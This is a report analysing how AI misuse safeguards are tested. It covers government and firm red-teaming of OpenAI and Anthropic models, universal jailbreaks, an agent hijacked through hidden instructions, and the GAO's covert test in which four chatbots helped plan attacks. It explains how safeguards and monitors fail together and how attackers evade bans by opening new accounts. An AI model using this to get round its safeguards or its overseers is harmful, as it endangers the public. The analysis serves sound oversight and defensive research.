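*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that multiplying the layers' pass rates gives the overall success rate only if the layers fail independently. If attacks pass three layers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the product is 0.006, so 0.6% of attacks should succeed. But the attacks that pass the first two layers are the best-disguised ones. If 90% of them also pass the third, the success rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8%, three times as high. If the second layer also passes half of what gets through the first, the rate is 4.5%.

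Assuming that safeguards fail independently can produce an enormous error when their individual failure rates are low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of techniques that would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. Even a small shared weakness would make the second figure far too low.

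Engineers have known for decades that components can fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written versions of the same program did not fail independently. To account for this, reliability engineers estimate a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a cause common to all the components. If two components each fail 10% of the time and a fifth of those failures have a common cause, both fail about 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent.

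When one language model checks another, both can fail for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a second monitor from another company may help, but earlier research cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found that models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most cases where both erred. A different kind of monitor may be a better choice. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

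To measure dependence, testers can send the attacks that pass one layer on to the next. With the rates above, 5,000 attacks would leave 500 after the first layer and 100 after the second. If the third layer failed independently of the first two, about 30 would get through, but testers would count 90. If they ran all 5,000 attacks against the third layer alone, they would learn only that it lets through 30%.

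There is little evidence of this kind for whole campaigns. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* identifies one earlier study as the closest. That study measured seven layers around one open-weight model, but it tested only single-message jailbreaks. It also had no reviewers, so it could not test whether a cover story that deceived a monitor would deceive a reviewer too.

### Risks outside the score

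The confidence limit applies only to adversaries who resemble the testers. It doesn't cover an attacker who works at the AI company, writes in a language the testers don't speak, or is willing to use stolen identities. A red team can widen its range of testers and profiles, but it cannot sample from the system's future attackers.

Real attackers will also far outnumber the red team. If 1,000 people look for a universal jailbreak and each has a 0.1% chance of finding one in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For a red team of ten people with the same ability, it is about 1%.

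Once someone publishes the jailbreak, other adversaries can use it without the skill or time it took to find. A score of "100 expert hours" may then fall to a few minutes for anyone who has read the forum post. The company then needs to find the post and fix the weakness quickly. Testers can measure its response time by giving a new jailbreak to several accounts and recording how long it keeps working, but they can't know how widely a real one would spread.

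The developer may also change the system after the test. A new model may correctly interpret disguised requests that its predecessor could not, and slightly raising a monitor's threshold can let through attacks that the monitor used to stop. A staffing change can double the time to a decision even if the software stays the same. Every score should therefore come with the versions, thresholds and staffing levels used in the test.

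Repeating the full test after every change would take too long. For studies of uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier experiments to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. A developer could use these predictions to decide which models most need another human study. But the earlier relationship may not hold for a model with a new ability, such as working on its own for days. To check the safeguards after each update, the developer can rerun a few earlier campaigns, including those that came closest to success, and repeat the full test if any gets further than before.

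## What tests arranged with developers have found

Most published results on AI safeguards come from tests arranged with developers, who usually help the attackers. This help makes weaknesses easier to find, but it often removes obstacles that a real adversary would face, such as the risk of losing an account.

### Four ways to arrange a test

Developers hire specialist firms, give government institutes access, pay bounties for flaws, and submit their models to public competitions. Their accounts of this work do not specify what the testers may publish, so the table shows what has become public.

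| Testers | Access | What has become public |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted firms | A testing interface that shows which stage blocked a request | The developer's summary |
| Government institutes | Unreleased safeguards, models without refusals, internal policies, and the monitors' scores or reasoning | Posts by the developers, and the institutes' own reports, which sometimes leave out the models' names |
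| Bounty hunters | The guarded model | Hours spent, and whether anyone found a universal jailbreak |
| Competition entrants | Models or agents in the organiser's arena | Research papers and average success rates |

Developers also consult outside specialists on narrower questions. Anthropic, for example, works with experts on individual policy topics in what it calls policy vulnerability testing.

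Inside information can save testers a lot of time. For example, a tester who sees the classifier's score learns whether the latest attempt came closer to evading detection than the one before.

Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), argues that bounties and expert teams complement each other. A bounty brings in many reports from people with varied skills, while a specialist team is better at finding subtle flaws that require detailed technical knowledge. But a bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret. Testers who doubt they will earn anything may quit after an hour, so the total hours are a poor measure of how hard the best testers worked.

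### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" models, its internal policy on biological misuse and access to the monitors' chain of thought. OpenAI switched off some safeguards during the tests so that AISI could examine others separately.

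The testers looked for universal jailbreaks. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. It also evaluated later versions of its monitors against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

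Some of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A benchmark of the classifier could not have revealed these faults, because even a perfect classifier cannot flag text that never reaches it. OpenAI singled out the end-to-end testing as especially useful for this reason.

OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, so this work did not test whether flagged activity would lead to a ban. According to OpenAI, by the end AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its testers set off many flags while developing one. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried the same thing, eventually leading to a ban.

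This is plausible, but it depends on what happens after each flag. Suppose an attacker sets off 200 flags while developing a jailbreak, and each flag has an independent 2% chance of leading to a ban. The chance that a single account is never banned is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. But if the attacker opens a new account after every ban, they lose only about four accounts on average.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, examined whether an outsider could hijack ChatGPT agent while it was working for an honest user. Its testers received early access and later attacked the released product.

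CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take remote control of the computers the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then they combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

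Separate tests of the software and the model could easily have missed this attack. But the result is not evidence about misuse monitors or bans, because the account holder in this scenario is the victim.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account of work with CAISI and AISI on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. The two institutes had tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

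Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then adapt it to models with more safeguards. They could also use the unprotected versions as a standard for judging how much useful content a jailbreak had obtained. Anthropic shared its classifier scores, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policy prohibited. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

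The institutes found several universal jailbreaks. After one of them, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

Anthropic gives no success rates or hours of work, so its account shows that the testers found serious weaknesses but not how hard these were to find. Anthropic also does not report whether human review or bans applied to the testers. The institutes advised the company on monitoring after release and on responding quickly to new attacks, but this advice did not test the people who carry out that work.

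The governments' notices contain less detail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, credited the work with "concrete security improvements" and directed readers to the two companies' posts. AISI did the same. Most of the public evidence about these tests therefore comes from the companies whose safeguards the institutes attacked.

### The time needed for a universal jailbreak

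AISI has published a more useful measure of difficulty, the amount of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to obtain forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares biological misuse attacks on two systems released six months apart. A tester needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. Attacking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak.

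That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, not the whole industry. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences and which products they choose to protect.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Testers also often found it much easier to jailbreak a system for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse.

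At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, and ten minutes would cost $33. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has nearly $30,000, so he could pay for seven hours if he found an expert willing to help him. AISI expects that he would need far longer than its testers did if he had to do the work himself.

An outside expert might also need more than seven hours if AISI's testers had inside information or accounts protected from bans. AISI does not report whether they had either in this comparison. It cautions that getting a model to comply does not prove that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

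Human hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated attack might take little human effort but a lot of computing, so test results would have to report both.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It found another in 2026 while testing the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. Using OpenAI's requests meant the testers did not have to guess what its policy prohibited.

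AISI still sees value in safeguards that experts can beat. The cost of building a model with a given capability tends to fall, so a dangerous capability that only a few companies' models have today will probably spread. Strong safeguards on those models can delay misuse while governments and other defenders prepare. This argument does not apply to dangers that open-weight models already pose, since users can cheaply remove the models' safeguards and developers can't patch downloaded copies.

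### Claude Fable 5, from finding to repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic added so it could offer the model to the public.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours also produced none. However, InfoQ (2026) notes that AISI had made progress towards one in early testing.

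Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ties the order to a safeguard failure. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic does not say whether it arranged this test with Amazon.

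The published dates allow only a partial timeline of the repair.

| Stage | What happened | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The government issued its order without written details, and Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis for it | 12 June |
| Reproduction | Anthropic examined the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models | Within about two weeks |
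| Fix | Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour | By 30 June |
| Retest | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | By 30 June |
| Return to service | The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day | 19 days after the order |

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so a new variation might get past the classifier more often.

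The fix also made the product less useful to honest programmers, because the classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so these users may still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. OpenAI reported no such trade-off from its one-day repair of ChatGPT agent. A software flaw often has a precise fix, but a classifier has to distinguish an attacker's request from a similar one by someone repairing their own program.

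Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In its view, Amazon's technique only got requests within this margin past the safeguards. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if the government recalled models over findings this narrow, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

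The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little extra help. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The government's letter gave no technical reasons, so outsiders cannot properly compare its position with Anthropic's.

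The dispute also showed how little agreement there was about the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale based on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools offer.
- *Breadth* is the number of different harmful tasks for which it works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
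- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak would score low on the first three criteria if it worked on only one type of task, took hours of skilled effort, and gave a result that free software could match. If someone then posted it on a popular forum, its discoverability and the urgency of a fix would both rise sharply.

The scale would help a company decide which reports to handle first, but it measures capability gain against other models, so a jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous task will score low if several other developers' models already help with that task. Each developer could then leave its own weakness in place because the others had done the same.

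Anthropic also promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It will also give government partners earlier access to new models and safeguards, including safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak, so they can test them independently.

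### GPT-6 Astra

The four outside firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra combined human experts with automated attacks. They had worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew the company's policies and safeguards.

OpenAI judged jailbreaks first by how much forbidden behaviour they unlocked, then by how much they degraded the model's abilities. For cyber jailbreaks, it measured this degradation with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. A jailbreak is less dangerous if it leaves the model unable to write a working exploit.

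OpenAI reports that the four firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria. They may still have found weaker ones that unlocked little or damaged the model's performance. OpenAI does not say how many separate campaigns the firms ran or how many hours they took. If each firm counts as one independent campaign, four failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 53%. The firms presumably tried many approaches, so this limit may be too high, but the published result does not justify a much lower one.

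OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. These searches had access to the model's chain of thought and to internal safeguard policies, which may explain why they succeeded. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against adapted attacks when it published the results. OpenAI does not say whether the new jailbreaks met the criteria it had applied to the firms' findings, so its results may not conflict with theirs.

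One part of the automated work used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or more than eight days on a thousand of them. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models that wrote the attacks, so the total was higher. Few criminals could afford a search on this scale, though a state could.

OpenAI also measured how often its models resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks with the production monitors off. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which is some evidence that Astra's resistance extends beyond the jailbreaks it was trained on.

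The cheaper models in the same family did less well, with GPT-6 Sol refusing 81.3% of these attacks and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is still capable enough for the purpose, so a company that tests only its flagship may miss the easiest route to the same harm.

Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make an agent act against its user, using 1,810 attacks from its public 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with safeguards. The user was the victim, as in CAISI's test of ChatGPT agent. Because Gray Swan reused old attacks, no live adversary had an account that a reviewer could close.

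### Which safeguards were active

Most of these tests examined refusals and monitors. The developers rarely report what happened, or would have happened, to the testers' accounts.

| Test | Refusals and monitors | Human review and bans |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Active, except when OpenAI switched some off | Bans were off, so escalation was not tested |
| CAISI on ChatGPT agent | Security protections active | Not reported, and the attack was on an honest user |
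| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Several versions, from none to all | Not reported |
| AISI's comparison of expert hours | Active | Not reported |
| Four firms on Astra | Active | Not reported |

Anthropic said in June that for Fable 5 it combined its classifiers with monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks. It requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks. But its published results show only whether testers found a jailbreak, not how quickly anyone would have noticed one in use.

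None of these tests provides evidence that reviewers would have caught the testers or that bans would have stopped them. The closest was OpenAI's two-day exercise with ChatGPT agent, in which staff reviewed and banned red teamers' accounts, but only after the company had directed their traffic into the review queue.

A developer that protects testers from bans could still find out when each account would have reached human review by running the flags from the test through its normal enforcement rules afterwards. It could then ask the testers to repeat part of the attack from ordinary accounts, with bans turned on and without telling the reviewers, and count how many accounts it bans.

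Better disclosure would help too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside assessments should disclose, including the system under test, its tools, the testers' methods and resources, and the checks on the results. For safeguard tests, it would also be useful to disclose whether human review and bans were active and which staff knew about the test.

### Legal duties to test or audit

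Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risk. The article refers to testing the model, so a company could arguably comply without testing its reviewers or bans.

The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to safeguards robust to adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. They also commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and not found one.

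Illinois has turned to independent audits. An auditor can read records and interview staff to check whether a company followed its own safety plan, all without prompting the model, so an audit is a poor substitute for red teaming. But an auditor with access to the review queue could find out how long serious flags waited and how often reviewers dismissed them.

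## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies behind them. Unlike the arranged tests, this one could show whether a company would notice and stop an attacker it wasn't expecting. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

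### Design of the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the work as ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The full audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

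The GAO's covert tests have traditionally targeted federal agencies. Because this one targeted private companies, the report makes no recommendations, according to FedScoop, which drew on the GAO's video interview with Kevin Walsh, one of its directors.

The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid that causes economic harm. Each platform was tested once. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The GAO calls the platforms A to D in its detailed findings, so readers cannot tell which chatbot gave which answers. It also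 withheld the prompts and the methods that got past the safeguards.

The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). They then checked the chatbots' plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would work, and other experts told the GAO that the grid attacks would have an effect.

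IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the investigators changed some of these checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, so the GAO's description of the plans as "largely viable" is a judgement about their content.

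### What the platforms supplied

All four platforms resisted at first, but each gave the investigators usable information in under 12 hours of testing. All four proposed specific locations. Platforms A and B, which were tested with the mass-casualty scenario, also proposed an exact date and time. Platform D proposed a season, and Platform C gave no timing.

The limit of 12 hours is not directly comparable with the seven hours AISI's tester needed to get past biological safeguards. AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, while the GAO's investigators needed only enough help with one plan. The GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

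The plans contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, a map put roads in the wrong place, and another answer overlooked physical barriers at the site. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations" (invented facts). That seems to conflict with the wrong date, because only those two platforms proposed dates. He may have been referring only to the technical instructions.

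An attacker who relied on the wrong date or map might have failed, or might have noticed the mistake when visiting the site, as the investigators did. The errors make the plans less useful, but a company cannot count on such errors as a safeguard.

The investigators also met a lot of resistance. FedScoop reports that in the GAO's video interview, Walsh described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh pointed out that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

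### Detection, review and the police

In its summary, the GAO groups denying a request, removing information and suspending an account under one heading. Every platform did at least one of these. The responses differ in effect, because a user who is refused can try again from the same account, while a suspended user must at least find another one.

IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether these were safety measures or errors. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, both platforms in the grid scenario removed information they had already given. If these are the same two that removed parts of the chat histories, the suspension came from a platform in the mass-casualty scenario.

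If the company suspended the account because of the attack planning, it did so after the investigator already had the information. Removing text from a chat history can also come too late, because the user may have copied it. The removals are also poor evidence of detection, since a software fault could have caused them, or a monitor could have deleted the text without marking the account for review.

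Neither the GAO's summary nor press coverage of the full report mentions any human review of the investigators' accounts or any report to the police. Either could still have happened, because users can see a refusal or a suspension but may never learn that an employee read their messages or gave their names to the authorities. A reviewer or an automated system may have imposed the late suspension. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that OpenAI told ABC News it uses "monitoring, human review and enforcement", but this describes its general practice, not its handling of this account.

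The investigators' behaviour should have been fairly easy to notice. Suppose 100 of 300 prompts ended in refusals, all on one account and spread evenly over 12 hours, or about one every seven minutes. A rule that sent an account to a reviewer after 20 refusals about violent attacks would have sent this one in less than two and a half hours. The rule would also catch some novelists and researchers, so it would be better suited to starting a review than to imposing a ban.

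This calculation suggests that reviewers would have had to act within hours. If ordinary cases wait a day in the queue, the investigators would have finished before anyone reviewed the case. The calculation cannot show how many warnings the company received, because a model can refuse a request without a monitor flagging it.

A late review could still have been useful against a real attacker, who would need time to gather materials and travel to the target. Banning him the next day would do little if he already had a plan, but reporting him to the police might prevent the attack. For this kind of misuse, it is therefore especially important to know whether anyone at the four companies read the conversations, and whether the conversations met the company's threshold for a police report.

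### The companies' objections

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, sent written responses that the GAO included in its report. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. It mainly objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with other sources, such as an ordinary internet search, and so had not measured uplift.

The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. CBS News reports that it also acknowledged that the details were "not novel" and that many were available on the internet. But the GAO went on to claim a speed advantage it had not measured, saying the platforms had helped complete in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months".

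The GAO's claim may be right, since a chatbot can gather scattered information quickly. The GAO could have checked it by asking a second team to prepare plans for the same scenarios without AI and having the same experts judge the results. The chatbots would have saved little time if the second team needed 15 hours, but the claim would look much stronger if it needed 300. The comparison could also test the GAO's claim that the platforms might produce ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

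OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from. According to MeriTalk, the investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. The GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

That supports the finding that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but it doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed to the finished plan. An experienced investigator can spot and fill gaps in an answer that a novice might not notice. If the investigators had marked the source of each part of a plan, experts could have judged whether the plan still worked without the chatbot's contribution.

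The GAO largely accepted the statistical objections, agreeing with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. One successful campaign per platform is enough to support the GAO's main finding, but even a company that stopped 95% of such campaigns would have a 5% chance of failing its only test.

The different scenarios make comparisons even harder. A company might have strong safeguards against questions about explosives and weak ones against questions about the grid, so its result could depend on which scenario it was randomly assigned. With only two platforms in each scenario, randomisation could not even out such differences.

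SpaceXAI objected to the choice of accounts. It said it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that the GAO's paid American accounts were lower risk than free or foreign ones. The GAO may therefore have tested Grok where its safeguards were relatively relaxed. But an attacker can also pay for an American subscription, so it seems fair to test paid accounts.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the test. SpaceXAI, for example, told the GAO that it had changed its models' training and its moderation so that Grok would refuse harmful requests even when users hid their intent. The GAO agreed that it had tested the platforms at one point in time. Its findings are therefore weak evidence about the models on sale in November, but a new test would be needed to confirm the improvements the companies described.

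According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 earlier responses, this time using GPT-6 Astra, which generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI also said that Astra refused the prompts behind three earlier responses that had fallen short of its policies. The GAO's report contains no independent verification of these results.

A replay is easier for a model to pass than a live attack. The investigators wrote their prompts for an older model and could change their approach when it refused, whereas a replay repeats the same prompts however Astra responds. A replay also tests only the model's responses, not whether OpenAI would notice the user or close the account.

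If the three faulty responses were among the 325, ChatGPT answered acceptably more than 99% of the time by OpenAI's standard. The investigators still obtained the information they wanted. They may have needed only a few bad answers, or they may have combined them with answers OpenAI considered harmless.

### Covert and arranged tests compared

Each method provides evidence that the other usually lacks.

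| What the testers want to learn | Covert test | Arranged test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company notices an attacker it does not expect | Testers can see suspensions, but not internal reviews | Possible only if bans are on and reviewers do not know about the test |
| Whether the product on sale has gaps | Testers use the same product as other customers | Testers may use prototypes or special accounts |
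| Which safeguard failed | Testers usually have to guess | The developer can share monitor scores and switch off individual safeguards |
| How much a jailbreak weakens the answers | Testers have no unguarded version to compare | The developer can supply one |
| Whether a repair works | Testers need another round after the company learns of the flaw | Testers can attack each new version as the developer finishes it |

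The main advantage of a covert test is that the company cannot prepare for it by warning its reviewers, exempting the testers from bans or choosing which version of the chatbot they test. The GAO also controlled what it published, whereas most public evidence from AISI's and CAISI's arranged tests comes from the developers' own posts.

Tests arranged with the developer are much better for finding and fixing faults, because testers and developers can work out together why an attack succeeded. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI custom tools. After the GAO's covert test, by contrast, Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. In an October letter it was still asking for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

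Keeping the prompts secret also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the GAO's work. The GAO had good reason to do so, since publishing them could have helped real attackers. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the findings at all.

A covert test could provide much more information if the companies shared their records afterwards. If the GAO gave each chatbot company the investigators' account names and session times, the company could look up when its monitors first flagged the accounts, whether a person opened the case, and what that person decided. The GAO could then publish the dates and decisions without revealing any prompts. This would settle whether the late suspension followed a human review and whether anyone considered calling the police.

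### The response in Congress

Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She announced that one of the committee's first hearings would examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and that the committee would prioritize legislation. According to IBTimes UK, she wants stronger safeguards before companies release models, regular updates to those safeguards, and reports of illegal activity to law enforcement.

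Hassan called a major AI-assisted attack "a question of when, not if" unless Congress acts. The GAO's test cannot support so firm a prediction, because it did not measure how many people would attempt such an attack or how much AI would improve their chances. Homeland Security News Wire argues more narrowly that the chatbots' safeguards are a weak first defence, and that the danger depends on the defences behind them, most of which are unfinished.

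In March 2026 Representative Pfluger, a Republican, separately asked the GAO to review what is known about how AI has changed terrorists' capabilities, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). That review could provide some evidence of whether real attackers are getting the kind of help that the investigators obtained.

Hassan is also considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing. If the law required tests only before release, companies could comply without showing how their reviewers handle live traffic. To cover the failures that the GAO's test left unexplained, the law would also have to require tests after release, with bans active and reviewers not told about the tests. It would also have to give testers access to records of the reviewers' actions.
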